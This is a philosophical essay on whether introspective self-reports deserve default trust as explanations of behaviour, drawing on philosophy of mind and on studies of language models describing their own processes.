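# Whether introspective self-reports should be the default basis for explaining behaviour, in humans and AI

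## Background: belief, self-reports and explanation

A self-report is a statement that a person or an AI system makes about its own mental or internal states, or about why it acted. Social science relies heavily on such statements. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) cites investigators who had asked people why they preferred a political candidate or a detergent, why they married or divorced, and why they moved house. Users now ask AI systems the same kind of question. The issue is whether the answers should be the default basis for explaining behaviour, so that a listener accepts what the speaker says unless there is reason to doubt it, or whether they should be tested like any other claim.

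Ruth turns down a job, and when a friend asks why, she says the commute was too long. The friend will probably accept this, but the answer involves three separate questions. Does Ruth believe the commute is long? Did that belief lead her to refuse, or did something else, such as the coldness of the manager who interviewed her? And would the friend, who knows where the office is and what the trains are like, have given the same explanation without asking? Ruth could be right about the commute and wrong about why she refused. She could also be right about both and still know nothing about her decision that her friend could not have guessed.

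### Belief, awareness and causal role

Philosophers use "believe" to mean, roughly, take something to be true. People can believe something without reflecting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief gives the example that we have heads, which most adults believe but few are thinking about. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls a belief occurrent while it is at the front of the mind, and standing (or dispositional) the rest of the time. For example, Ruth's belief about the commute is occurrent while she studies the timetable and standing while she sleeps.

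A person can believe something without being aware of believing it. Ruth is thinking about trains as she reads the timetable, and she becomes aware of her belief as a belief only when she turns her attention to herself, for example in response to her friend's question. If she then says "I think it's too far", sincerely and without looking for evidence about herself, she has made an avowal. An unconscious belief is one that guides thought or action although its holder does not, or cannot readily, avow it. A standing belief that Ruth would avow as soon as anyone asked does not count as unconscious.

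People sometimes act against what they sincerely say they believe. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2008) describes a person who endorses a claim with full conviction whenever she thinks about it, but whose automatic reactions, decisions and passing remarks conflict with it. Suppose Ruth sincerely says that an hour is too long to travel, but drives an hour each way to a climbing wall three evenings a week. Schwitzgebel suggests that there is occurrent judgment but no occurrent belief, and that belief consists of broader dispositions. If he is right, Ruth can report her judgment correctly and still misreport her belief.

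Even if Ruth certainly has a belief, and knows that she has it, the belief may have played no part in her decision. The course notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* reproduce a 1963 passage in which the philosopher Donald Davidson points out that someone can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without that reason being why she did it. Davidson held that the reason for which a person acts is a favourable attitude (such as wanting free evenings) together with a belief (such as that the job would take them up), and that the pair causes the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains that this view implies counterfactuals. For example, Ruth would have taken the job if she had thought the commute short, or if she had not cared about her evenings. She cannot check these claims against her memory, because they concern circumstances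 that never arose. They are also imperfect tests of why she acted. If the manager would have put her off anyway, she would have refused the job even if the office had been next door, yet the commute may still have been the reason she refused.

*Reasons for Action* also distinguishes the reason that motivates an agent, which is the consideration she takes to favour the act, from a reason that explains the act. Othello kills Desdemona because, as he sees it, she has been unfaithful. His jealousy helps to explain the killing, but it is not a consideration he acts on. Similarly, Ruth may have refused in the light of the commute, while resentment of the manager explains why an hour's travel seemed too much to her when she puts up with it for the climbing wall. Her reason report would then accurately describe how she saw the choice but explain it poorly.

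### Introspection

Ruth is usually said to know these things about herself by introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives three minimal conditions for it. First, the process must yield judgments about mental states or events, so reading a timetable does not count. Second, it must yield judgments about one's own mind only. A woman who learns that she is angry by seeing her face in a mirror has not introspected, because she could learn of anyone's anger that way. Third, the judgments must concern mental life that is going on now or has only just passed. Many philosophers also require that introspection be direct, detect a state that was already there, or take some effort, but they do not agree on these additions.

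The time limit on introspection matters when people report their reasons. In ordinary speech, people can "introspect" about why they left a partner last month, but philosophers wouldn't call this introspection because the decision is too far in the past. If the friend asks Ruth in autumn why she refused a job in spring, she can rely only on her memory and her general knowledge of herself.

Privileged access is information about oneself that an equally informed observer does not have. Nisbett and Wilson turned this idea into a test. Psychologists had counted a person as aware of an influence if she reported it correctly. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that the report must also be more accurate than the guesses of observers who have only a general description of the situation, so a correct report alone is not evidence of privileged access.

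### Contents and processes

When Ruth says "I was thinking about the train", she reports a content, something present in her mind, but when she says "The train is why I said no", she reports a process, how contents and circumstances produced her choice. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that people have any direct access to such processes. They accepted, however, that a person knows what she is attending to and what sensations she is having, and that she knows more than observers do about her emotions, evaluations and plans.

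People can easily mistake the content of their thinking for the process behind it. When an acquaintance of Nisbett and Wilson was asked how he had just recalled his mother's maiden name, he said he first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. He had reported an intermediate step but hadn't explained how he recalled his uncle's surname.

Still, access to contents can improve a reason report. Ruth knows whether she had thought about the journey before she refused, and if she hadn't, she can rule out an explanation that her friend would find natural. A man who knows that he hates strangers slapping him on the back is better placed than a bystander to explain his sudden bad mood. Nisbett and Wilson accepted both kinds of case, though they thought idiosyncratic reactions like the man's were rare. They added that private contents can also mislead, since what was most vivid to Ruth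 may have had little to do with her choice.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection have mistaken its target: they look for knowledge of the causes of a decision process, when people introspect the process itself. On this view, Ruth could observe herself hesitating and comparing without knowing what caused her decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves room for a similar reply, because few contemporary accounts of introspection base its special standing on knowledge of causes. This reply may well defend introspection, but it doesn't support reports of reasons, because the friend was asking about the cause.

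### Defaults and three policies

A default is an assumption that stands until there is reason to give it up, and a defeater is evidence that provides such a reason. If Ruth takes another job a week later with a longer commute, her friend has evidence that her explanation was false. If Ruth has told different people different stories, her friend has evidence that she is an unreliable source, whether or not this story is true.

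This default assumes far less than infallibility. *Introspection*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an infallible introspective belief as one that cannot be false, and hardly any philosopher or psychologist now thinks that introspective beliefs in general are infallible. The default is closer to what the philosopher William Alston called self-warrant, the view that an introspective belief about one's own state is justified simply because it is such a belief, although it may turn out to be wrong. When someone mentions an itch on her left leg, it would be absurd to demand her evidence. But self-warrant covers only her own belief about her state. A default for explaining behaviour extends that justification to a listener and to beliefs about causes, and both extensions need an argument.

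A default also differs from mere evidence, which should get only as much weight as its reliability justifies. Anyone who treats Ruth's answer as evidence has to estimate how often people give that answer when it is false. Suppose the friend initially thinks it 50 per cent likely that the commute was the cause, and that 90 per cent of people who refuse a job because of the commute say so. If 10 per cent of people who refuse for some other reason also blame the commute, Ruth's answer raises the probability to 90 per cent. If 60 per cent of them do, because a commute is a polite and plausible thing to blame, it raises the probability only to 60 per cent. Someone who relies on a default skips this calculation until a defeater turns up.

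One policy is to believe a self-report unless something defeats it. This takes little effort and respects first-person authority, the standing that only a speaker's own statements about her mind have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an analogy from the philosopher Crispin Wright. Whoever has the kaleidoscope is the person to ask about its colours, even though she might be colour-blind without knowing it. But a report can go undefeated even when it is wrong. Nisbett and Wilson imagine an insomniac who blames the stress in his life. He can always find some stress, and if he sleeps well in a terrible week he can conclude that exhaustion overcame the insomnia, so experience is unlikely to correct him.

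A track-record policy weights each report by how accurate similar reports have been. The weight therefore depends on which reports count as similar, since Ruth may be very reliable about her headaches but unreliable about her motives. The policy also needs an independent way to check reports. An experimenter can check reports about causes by varying the circumstances and seeing what changes. Reports about attitudes are harder to check because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no practicable measure that philosophers generally allow to override a person's own report.

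A mechanism-first policy starts instead with behaviour and whatever is known of the mechanism behind it, and treats the report as one more thing to explain. The friend would look at which jobs Ruth has taken and refused, and would ask why Ruth mentions the commute at all. This is laborious with people, and most of the mechanism is hidden. Someone who ignored reports altogether would often not know which explanations to examine.

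People can apply different policies to different reports, and a policy of accepting reports by default comes close to keeping a track record if it recognises enough defeaters. The policies differ most when there is no other evidence. In that case, the friend who accepts by default believes Ruth, the friend who keeps a track record has only a probability that she is right, and the friend who wanted a mechanism has no explanation yet.

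### Language models

Anyone who asks an AI system why it did something faces the same choice. Most of these systems are language models, which developers train on a vast quantity of text, much of it written by people, to predict what comes next. Developers usually train them further to answer as an assistant. As a model processes text, it computes large arrays of numbers called activations. It uses them to assign a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, then the software picks one and the cycle repeats. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers with access to a model can record its activations, change them and run the same input again, which no one can do with Ruth.

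Informed self-reports from language models could make the models' behaviour easier for users to understand, as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. They would also let linguists question a model about grammar much as they question native speakers, a use that *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) considers.

But a model can describe itself fluently without drawing on any information about itself, because it has learned to continue human writing, which is full of reports of thinking, feeling and deciding. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) describe asking Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in late 2024 for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The description had six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and included the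 claim that Gemini had read the poem aloud several times, which it could not do. Nor could it revise the poem before answering, though a model with a chain of thought can. A charitable reader can match some of the other steps to the computation, since the opening rhymes do influence later ones, but Comșa and Shanahan judged imitation of human reports to be by far the most plausible source of the description.

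They allow that a model which can imitate introspection may also be capable of it. People, too, answer fluently when asked why they acted, whether or not they know. They define a model's self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. Their positive example involves temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. They told an older Gemini model, running at a low temperature, that it had such a setting. Its output gave the correct estimate, "relatively low", and cited the consistency of its recent responses. At a high temperature, the same prompt produced no accurate report.

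Comșa and Shanahan count the correct estimate as a minimal case of introspection. This is hard to reconcile with the condition that introspection works only on one's own mind, because a person reading the same responses could draw the same conclusion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies a question about humans directly to models, namely whether they have any access to themselves that an outside observer lacks. Researchers can separately test whether a report depends on the internal state it describes by changing the activations and seeing whether the report changes to match. A model could pass that test and still be no better informed about itself than a researcher who reads the activations directly.

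## The claim that conscious belief comes first

Some philosophers doubt that a state with no connection to consciousness could be a belief. "Priority of conscious belief" is a name for a family of such views, which treat conscious belief as the basic case and unconscious belief as a departure from it or derived from it. No single author holds all of them, and an argument for one may not support another.

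In a traditional form of the claim, believing is an event, the act of assenting to a proposition. Someone who hasn't thought about the boat race for weeks can still believe that Oxford will win, but only in the sense that he would assent if he considered the question. Recent versions allow that beliefs are lasting states and differ over how those states depend on consciousness.

### Belief as something its holder knows

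The philosopher Eric Marcus, in *To Believe is to Know that You Believe*, defends the boldest version. Nobody, he argues, can believe something without knowing that she believes it, any more than an object can be red without having a colour. His argument has three premises, in which p stands for any proposition:

1. A person believes that p only if she is able to assert p honestly.
2. She is able to assert p honestly only if she is able to avow the belief that p.
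3. She is able to avow the belief that p only if she knows that she believes it.

The first premise depends on what an ability is. Hector may be able to ace a logic exam even while the paper is locked in the professor's desk, because he lacks only the opportunity. He may also have the ability but be unable to use it because of a swarm of bees or a bad headache. Marcus calls such obstacles masks, and some are psychological, such as a lack of confidence. As a test, he imagines someone who knows that a woman is a chess grandmaster and asks how she can beat a five-year-old. The question makes sense only if it is about opportunities or masks. He thinks the same is true when someone knows that Alma believes something and asks how she can say so. Alma needs no further ability, so he concludes that having the belief already gives her the ability to say so.

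The second premise rests on the difference between asserting something and merely uttering the words. A woman who asserts that the subway is safe understands that she is presenting herself as believing it. If a listener asks, "So you actually believe it's safe?" and she replies that she hadn't realised she did, her first remark no longer looks like an assertion. It would seem just as odd if she replied that she had noticed her belief right away, since an honest speaker is already in a position to avow what she believes and doesn't need to notice it. This would also explain why "The subway is safe, but I don't believe it is" sounds absurd, a puzzle known as Moore's paradox.

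Marcus supports the third premise with a claim about acting for reasons. To walk to a restaurant because it is open, a person must know that it is open. If it is closed, she walks there only because she believes it is open. Similarly, a dating service might tend to work well for people who believe p. A woman who can avow that belief could sign up for the reason that she holds it, and Marcus argues that she could do so only if she knew that she held it.

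Even if all three premises are true, it is puzzling that merely being in a state should guarantee knowledge of being in it. Marcus tries to remove the puzzle with a theory that to believe p is to view p as what one ought to believe. Suppose a poker player decides that her opponent is bluffing because he seems eager to show his hand. On this theory, her belief is already a view about what she ought to believe, so she doesn't reach it by first concluding that she ought to believe he is bluffing. When she says "I believe he's bluffing", she only expresses that view.

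One case is awkward for this theory. If the CIA shows a man overwhelming evidence that his wife is a Russian spy, he may say that he ought to believe it and still not believe it. Marcus replies that the man was deliberating in a disengaged way, without putting his own beliefs at risk, and that the theory concerns the view people characteristically reach when their beliefs are at risk. This reply deals with the case, but makes it hard to say what the relevant view is without mentioning belief.

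Marcus restricts his thesis to states for which it makes sense to ask a person's reasons, even if she answers that she has none. This excludes implicit bias. It also excludes the fear someone feels beside a floor-to-ceiling window, because she may not think, even slightly, that she will fall. Marcus accepts that animals and very young children do not have beliefs in his sense.

### Repressed beliefs

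Self-deception looks like a clear counterexample. Marcus imagines two brothers, Alfred and William, both painters. After Alfred became famous and disappeared, galleries that had ignored William became interested in him. Deep down, William believes they only want to reach Alfred, but he boasts to his friends that the art world has discovered his work and flies into a rage if they doubt it. Marcus holds that William can still state the truth honestly, but that his dread of returning to his old misery masks this ability.

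Marcus treats repression the same way. A surgeon can remove a tumour even though he needs nurses and equipment, so a patient who needs a therapist's help to avow a belief may already be able to avow it. People can avow some beliefs at once, others after they overcome denial, and the most deeply repressed only with a therapist.

If this is right, William also knows that he believes the unwelcome truth, and he is hiding both the belief and the knowledge from himself. Marcus supports this by pointing to William's touchiness. He argues that a belief William was unaware of should disturb him no more than an undetected burglar would. Marcus grants that this argument is too quick to be decisive. A simpler explanation is that the galleries' indifference to his paintings hurts William, and believing in that indifference could hurt him whether or not he was aware of the belief.

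The philosopher Adam Leite attacked the first two premises, drawing partly on clinical practice. Marcus quotes and answers his cases in *Replies to Leite, Shaw, and Campbell*. In one, a speaker says he believes that a man is reliable but admits that the man's charm may have swayed him. Leite takes this to be a belief that the speaker could not honestly assert. Marcus calls it weak belief, a class that includes hunches, suspicions and educated guesses, and says his thesis does not cover it. He uses "belief" to mean the state in which reasoning concludes, which leaves no room for doubt, and much of what people ordinarily call belief does not meet that standard.

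Leite also contrasts two patients whose therapist has pointed out a belief. One says he had never recognised it, and the other says he had always kind of known. Marcus accepts the contrast but counts only the second patient as a believer in his sense, because the first had been reasoning as if he endorsed something he did not. Marcus treats implicit bias like the first patient's case. When a hiring committee member sees that he gives female logicians low marks, he may accept that a bias guided him without feeling that he had known it all along.

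A harder case is the patient who believes that she is worthless and unlovable, but recognises that her husband loves her. She knows about the belief, judges it false, and still has it. Marcus answers that knowing about a belief is different from having it in mind. To have this one in mind, she would have to adopt a point of view from which her husband could not love her, and she can't do that while she recognises that he does. Marcus thinks she keeps the ability to assert the belief even if this conflict always stops her, much as a glass would still be fragile if God held it together every time it fell. The reply is consistent, but it makes the first premise very hard to refute, because it allows a person to have the ability to assert something that she could never actually assert.

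Leite's best objection is to comparing the patient in therapy with the surgeon. A smart undergraduate who has not taken logic could pass the final if she acquired the skills, but it doesn't follow that she is able to pass it now. Leite asks why the patient should resemble the surgeon and not this student. Marcus replies that repression is a response to awareness. The patient pushed the painful thought away because she once had it in mind, so the therapist only has to help her bring it back, whereas the student has never had the skill.

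This answer makes the thesis depend on a patient's history. If a belief shaped her life but was never conscious, Marcus must say that it was not a belief in his sense. Past awareness may not be enough either. A woman who spoke Welsh as a child can forget it so completely that she has to learn it again, and a patient who could once avow a belief may likewise no longer be able to.

### Shaw on knowing and being able to act

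James Shaw objected to the third premise. To ride a particular bicycle intentionally, a person must be aware of it, but she does not lose the ability to ride it when she stops being aware of it. Similarly, someone may need to know a fact to act on it, but still have the ability to act on it without knowing it. If so, a self-deceived person could be able to act in light of her belief without knowing that she has it.

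Marcus replies that riding is a skill, whereas acting on a fact requires seeing the fact as a reason. If he wants rain but doesn't know that a button in front of him will produce it, he can still press the button. But the fact that it will produce rain can't be his reason for pressing it, since that connection isn't part of the world as he sees it. He concedes that this shows only that the person must know or believe the fact, which is weaker than his premise. To show that the person must know it, he relies on a separate argument that an avowal expresses knowledge that can't be broken down into a belief plus evidence for it.

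Shaw also observed that people say a self-deceived man knew all along, on some level, but not that he knew all along that he knew. Marcus answers with the example of a man who keeps finishing his brother's sentences to undermine him, but sincerely says he is trying to help. If the man is undermining his brother intentionally, he must know that this is his aim, so he must know something he is hiding from himself. The example works only if he really does intend to undermine his brother. A critic could say that hostility causes him to interrupt without his having that aim.

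Finally, Shaw suggested that Marcus needs only a weaker thesis, that people know the beliefs they can easily recall. Marcus thinks this would invite a more extreme view, that people stop having a belief when they stop thinking about it. Someone who has seen the forecast still believes that it will rain while he thinks about breakfast, unlike a man in a windowless flat who would form the belief only on stepping outside. If people keep a belief while thinking about something else, Marcus sees no reason why they should not also keep their knowledge of it. The comparison is fair for the belief about rain, which the person who saw the forecast can recall at will, but the dispute was about beliefs that people cannot recall at will.

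A weaker requirement leaves out self-knowledge. Overgaard and Salice, in *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis*, argue that a state is a belief only if its owner is disposed to access its content in a conscious judgment. On this view, William believes that the galleries want his brother only if he is disposed to consciously judge that they do, which is a judgment about the galleries rather than about himself. Overgaard and Salice apply the requirement to groups and argue that if there is no group consciousness, a committee or a company cannot literally have beliefs of its own.

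### Unconscious content derived from conscious content

John Searle calls a mental state intentional if it is about something. He claims that every unconscious intentional state must be accessible in principle to consciousness, and he calls this the Connection Principle. It applies to desires and perceptions as well as beliefs. Searle presents it as a claim about what mental states are, and he does not assume that people know their own minds especially well.

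Searle starts from the claim that a mental state is always about its object under some aspect, a feature he calls aspectual shape. The evening star and the morning star are both Venus, but a woman can believe that the evening star is beautiful without believing that the morning star is. Suppose she has this belief unconsciously. According to Searle, the only facts about it at that moment are facts about her neurons, and neurons have no aspectual shape. Something must still make it a belief about the evening star, and the only candidate he finds is her brain's ability to cause conscious thoughts about Venus as the evening star. He concludes that an unconscious state gets its aspectual shape from the conscious state it could produce, so a state that could never become conscious would have no aspectual shape and would not be mental.

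Searle's view would remove much from psychology. Cognitive scientists explain speech and vision by unconscious rules that nobody could bring to mind, and he concludes that these rules are not mental phenomena. He holds that there is only a brain mechanism and the function it serves.

Uriah Kriegel (2003), in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, separates several claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that only a creature that can have conscious states can have intentional states. The second, the Connection Principle, is that every intentional state could be conscious. The second claim entails the first but not the reverse, since a conscious creature might have some intentional states that could never become conscious. A third and much stronger claim, which goes beyond Searle's view, is that only conscious states are genuinely about anything.

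Kriegel also asks what "could be conscious" means. In the loosest sense, perhaps even an amoeba could be conscious, but that kind of possibility would follow from any fact at all, including the fact that the amoeba is seven microns long. He therefore suggests that a state is potentially conscious if the laws of psychology allow it to be conscious.

Ned Block thought that the words "in principle" undermined Searle's argument. Searle had discussed people who want water but have a blockage that keeps the desire from ever becoming conscious. He counted their desire as accessible in principle because they have the same brain state that produces a conscious desire in everyone else. Block pointed out that some English speakers pronounce the "ng" in "singer" differently from the "ng" in "finger", and that they extend the pattern to new words. If they learn that to "bling" is to look under tables,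 they pronounce "blinger" like "singer". They seem to follow a rule without being aware of it. Block then asked readers to imagine people more conscious than we are, who have the same rule in the same brain state and are aware of using it. By Searle's own reasoning, ordinary speakers merely have a blockage, so their rule is accessible in principle too. A similar argument would apply to any unconscious rule that cognitive scientists propose, and the Connection Principle would then exclude nothing.

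Block's other criticism was that "conscious" has more than one sense. In one sense, a state is conscious if it is available for reasoning and reporting. Two states could then be exactly alike except that only one is available, and it is hard to see why that difference should give an aspect to one and not the other. Searle rejected this sense of the word. In another sense, a state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Searle must then show that there is nothing it is like to be in the states he excludes, and their owner's inability to report them does not show this. Block gave the example of drivers who arrive at the office and remember nothing of the journey. Searle replied that such drivers are conscious of the road at the edge of their attention, since otherwise they would crash. He may be right about drivers, but his reply doesn't settle the case of the pronunciation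 rule.

Kriegel finds a weakness in the claim that neurons have no aspectual shape. Neurons are related in many ways to the world outside the head, and naturalistic philosophers hope to explain aspects by those relations. Searle doubts that they can, because any causal relation a brain state has to rabbits it also has to undetached rabbit parts. But conscious thoughts are about rabbits rather than undetached rabbit parts, and Searle doesn't explain how. If some subtle natural relation makes this possible, an unconscious state might have it too. If no natural relation does, Searle must give up naturalism, and many philosophers would rather give up unconscious rules.

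Colin McGinn reaches a similar conclusion. A conscious experience of a laptop presents the laptop to someone, and he proposes that only states that present their objects to a subject are about those objects in their own right. Kriegel suggests how other states might acquire content from interpretation. If a woman says that she is flying to the capital of Georgia and boards a plane to Atlanta, observers can make sense of her behaviour by attributing to her the belief that Atlanta is the capital. Kriegel considers the argument about presentation compatible with naturalism, because scientists might eventually explain how objects are present to a subject. David Rosenthal's theory would reverse the dependence, however, because he holds that people are aware of a conscious state by having a further, normally unconscious state about it.

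### Believing as taking a stand

D. H. Mellor's theory of conscious belief resembles Rosenthal's. He started from the role of beliefs in producing action, which they can play without being conscious. When a belief becomes conscious, its holder comes to assent to the proposition, and Mellor proposed that to assent to a proposition is to believe that one believes it. On this view, the unconscious belief comes first and becomes conscious when its holder forms a second belief about it.

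Richard Moran argued that a belief does not become conscious just because the person also believes that he has it. A man may assume, without ever having thought about it, that his friend believes that dead men tell no tales, and he may assume the same about himself. He then believes that he believes it, but neither belief is conscious. Thinking explicitly about his belief is not enough either. He might infer from a letter he wrote last night that he still holds the opinion in it, or accept his analyst's view that he resents his brother. In each case he would learn a fact about himself, but the opinion or the resentment would not become conscious as a result.

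On Moran's account, the person's own stand on the question is missing. Moran thinks that "conscious" describes a belief in the way that "attentively" describes playing the piano. Playing attentively is a different way of playing, whereas observing a tree does not change the tree. A person who consciously believes something treats the belief as open to her own reasons and criticism. If someone asks whether she believes that it will rain, she ordinarily looks at the sky rather than into herself, and answers the question about her belief by answering the question about the weather. Philosophers call this pattern transparency.

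Moran regards transparency as a demand on a rational person. He accepts that people don't always meet it, but a failure to meet it shows that something has gone wrong. If a lender asks a borrower whether he intends to repay a loan and he says "As far as I can tell, yes", he has answered as though he were predicting somebody else's behaviour. He may have excellent evidence about himself, but the lender wanted a commitment.

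Moran gives conscious belief a more limited priority than Marcus or Searle does. He accepts that unconscious and tacit beliefs exist and explain what people do. For example, someone stuck on a problem may be relying on a false assumption that she has never put into words and that she stops believing as soon as she becomes conscious of it. Moran puts conscious belief first because a person speaks for herself when she makes up her mind about the world, and no amount of evidence about herself can replace that. Marcus quotes Moran's description of the ability to avow a belief as "the fundamental form of self-knowledge".

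### Unconscious belief as the normal case

In *The Unity of Unconsciousness*, Tim Crane (2017) argues that all beliefs are unconscious, because a belief is a disposition, and a disposition that lasts through dreamless sleep cannot itself be conscious. An exercise of the disposition can be conscious, as when someone thinks that the earth is round. But this thinking is an event, and it does not amount to believing, even when the person believes what they are thinking.

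Crane also doubts that beliefs are separate items. If they were, we should in principle be able to count them, yet nobody can seriously say how many beliefs a person has. He imagines Alice, Bert and Carol looking at the Houses of Parliament and all believing that this is the British Parliament. But Alice is an expert on the constitution, Bert takes "British" to mean "English", and Carol confuses parliament with government. Crane suggests that each of them has a single worldview, an unconscious structure that embodies all their dispositions to think and act. On this view, the sentence "She believes that this is the British Parliament" is a simplified model of part of that structure, as the solar system was a model of the atom.

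Crane points out, against Searle, that psychologists appeal to unconscious mental structures without difficulty. This is a weak answer, since Searle knew of the practice and wanted to correct it. Crane also concedes that conscious thoughts are generally more specific and determinate than the worldview behind them, which is close to what Searle said about aspects. They disagree about whether an unconscious state needs the conscious one to be about anything. Crane thinks it doesn't, because a worldview already belongs to a capacity whose purpose is to represent the world as it is.

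The dispute over the phrase "conscious belief" is partly verbal. Marcus agrees that people still believe things they are not thinking about, and Crane agrees that people consciously think what they believe. The substantive question is whether a state has to be open to conscious judgment to be a belief. Any answer is challenged by cases like that of Ruth, who sincerely says that an hour is too long to travel but makes hour-long drives to the climbing wall. In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne rejects what he calls intellectualism, the view that people in such cases believe what they say because speech and conscious judgment should take priority over behaviour in deciding what someone believes. The view's main attraction is the thought that belief is an intelligent state, and that only states involved in language and consciousness are sophisticated enough to qualify.

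Crane and Katalin Farkas say that people's conscious judgments normally fit the standing dispositions that guide their actions, though not always. Luís Augusto goes further and treats conscious beliefs as the exception.

### One unconscious state under each view

Suppose Ruth has a settled sense that she would have failed at the job she turned down. She sincerely denies it. But she has passed over every job of that difficulty, and she gets angry when her friend mentions it.

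Marcus would need to know whether the thought that she would have failed ever came to her. If it did and she pushed it away, she believes it, knows that she believes it, and is able to say so, although something stops her. If it never did, she has only been acting as if she believed it. Searle would ask whether the state could cause her to think, consciously, that she would have failed. If it couldn't, it would be only a condition of her brain that affects which jobs she takes. On the strongest claim Kriegel distinguishes, even a state that could become conscious is not about failure, or anything else, until it does.

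Mellor and Moran would both say that Ruth can have the belief without any of this. Mellor would add that it becomes conscious once she believes she has it. Moran would disagree. On his view, if her friend convinces her by listing the jobs she has avoided, she learns about the belief as an outsider would. It becomes conscious only when she considers for herself whether she would have failed, and she may then find that she doesn't think she would have.

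Crane would not find the state unusual, since Ruth's belief about the commute is unconscious too. He could add that there may be no definite answer to whether she believes that she would have failed, that the work was too hard or that other people would have done it better. Each of these sentences might be a reasonable model of the same outlook.

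## Does that claim justify trusting self-reports by default?

Many philosophers think that a listener may presume that a speaker is right about her own mind. Most of them base this presumption on how conversation or agency works, not on the claim that conscious belief is the basic case. They also apply it to what a person believes, wants or intends, which leaves open whether it covers why she acted. So even if conscious belief is the basic case, that may not entitle Ruth's friend to accept her word that she turned down the job because of the commute.

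### Grounds for the presumption

Davidson (2001), in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, asks why listeners may presume that a speaker is right when he sincerely says what he currently believes, wants or intends, but not when other people say the same about him. He accepts that the speaker can be wrong. Some philosophers had answered that people speak about their own minds without relying on evidence. Davidson thinks this describes the difference without explaining it, since a lack of evidence does not usually make a claim more trustworthy.

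*Davidson on Self-Knowledge* reconstructs Davidson's own explanation, using the example of someone who says "Wagner died happy". The speaker holds this sentence true partly because of what he means by it and partly because of what he believes. A listener may know that the speaker holds it true, but to discover his belief, the listener must also work out what he means, and could get that wrong. The speaker doesn't have to interpret himself. According to the paper, Davidson's reason for the presumption is that a speaker must usually know what he means, because otherwise his words would have no definite meaning for anyone to interpret.

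This doesn't require him to use words correctly. In "A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs", Davidson argues that listeners easily understand people who use the wrong word. When Sheridan's character Mrs Malaprop says "a nice derangement of epitaphs", she means a nice arrangement of epithets, and she knows this without needing clues. In an earlier essay, "First Person Authority", Davidson imagines two people who speak unrelated languages learning to communicate. The speaker can only apply his sounds consistently to things they can both see. He may fail to make himself interpretable, but if he succeeds, his words generally mean what he intends.

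William Child objected that a listener could give the speaker's words the meaning they have for everyone else, in which case the speaker might often be wrong about what they mean. Davidson would reject this, since he denied that communication depends on shared conventions. But even if Davidson's argument succeeds, it is of little help to Ruth's friend. Applied to "I refused because of the commute", it implies that Ruth knows what she means, and so knows that she believes the commute was her reason, but it doesn't imply that this belief is true.

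McGeer (2007), in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, credits Crispin Wright with the idea of a "default hypothesis" that people's claims about their own minds are correct. If someone who is sane, sincere and not deeply distracted says that she yearns for plum pudding, the listener should presume that she does. Others can still challenge the claim if it makes no sense of her behaviour. To explain why people have authority about their own intentions, Wright held that a person's judgment, made in good conditions, helps to determine what she intends and does not merely detect it.

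McGeer develops a similar idea using Richard Moran's example of a woman who observes every state of her own mind without error but can't control any of them. She would relate to her own anger as a telepath might relate to somebody else's. McGeer concludes that accuracy alone cannot explain why people connect authority over one's own mind with being a responsible agent. On McGeer's account, a person who is asked what she thinks considers what she ought to think and commits herself to it. She then has what McGeer calls "maker's knowledge". If her behaviour doesn't match, she can change it, retract what she said, apologise or explain. Listeners owe her some deference because they treat her as someone who can do this.

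This works better for the future than for the past. If Ruth says that she intends to avoid long commutes, she can make that true by avoiding them, but nothing she does now can make it true that she refused last month's job because of the commute. She may still turn down the next distant job to live up to that explanation, but this would give her friend poor evidence that the explanation was right about the first job.

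Parrott, in *Expressing First-Person Authority*, also appeals to agency, and he defends more than ordinary trust. He defends deferring to people about their own attitudes, which means treating what they say as more likely to be true than what other trustworthy people say. A driver defers to a mechanic about an engine because the mechanic knows more about it, but Parrott thinks that deference about attitudes is different. A mechanic becomes more credible when he cites further evidence. But suppose a man says he believes that a colleague is out to get him, and cites his therapist's diagnosis of paranoia and his own furtive glances at work. The more such evidence he gives, the less reason there seems to be to defer to him over the therapist. Expertise can also be shared, so two equally good mechanics deserve equal deference. Parrott thinks that a therapist who knew a man's attitudes as well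 as he did would still deserve less deference about them than the man himself.

Parrott's explanation for both differences is that people settle their own attitudes by judging what those attitudes ought to be. The speaker is like a baseball umpire, whose call makes a pitch a strike even if the fans had a better view. The account does not extend to sensations, because nobody settles those by judgment. Parrott concludes that research showing people are bad at detecting their own attitudes would not threaten deference to their self-reports, because that deference does not depend on how well they detect them.

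That conclusion is premature, because research could also show that people's judgments often fail to settle their attitudes. Ruth, for example, judges that an hour is too long to travel, yet she keeps making the hour-long drive to the climbing wall. If cases like hers were common, listeners who deferred to self-reports would end up with many false beliefs, regardless of what had entitled them to defer.

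### Is the presumption special to self-reports?

Barz (2018), in *Is There Anything to the Authority Thesis?*, doubts that philosophers have identified anything distinctive about self-reports. He asks for a description of first-person authority that is true of many self-reports, is not equally true of statements about other people, and raises a philosophical problem, not just a question for psychologists.

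The claim that nobody can reasonably doubt a sincere self-report is too strong. Barz mentions an initiation trick in which people tell a victim that they will brand her with a hot poker, then press an ice cube to her stomach. She cries out that she is in pain, but they have good reason to doubt it. A weaker proposal is that a listener may believe a self-report without supporting evidence if he has no reason to doubt it. Barz thinks this may well be true, but that it is just as true of reports about others. Suppose a visitor to a philosophy department asks where a colleague is, and a stranger replies that the colleague has collapsed with a stabbing pain in his chest. If a tourist may accept a stranger's directions to the station, the visitor may accept this report too.

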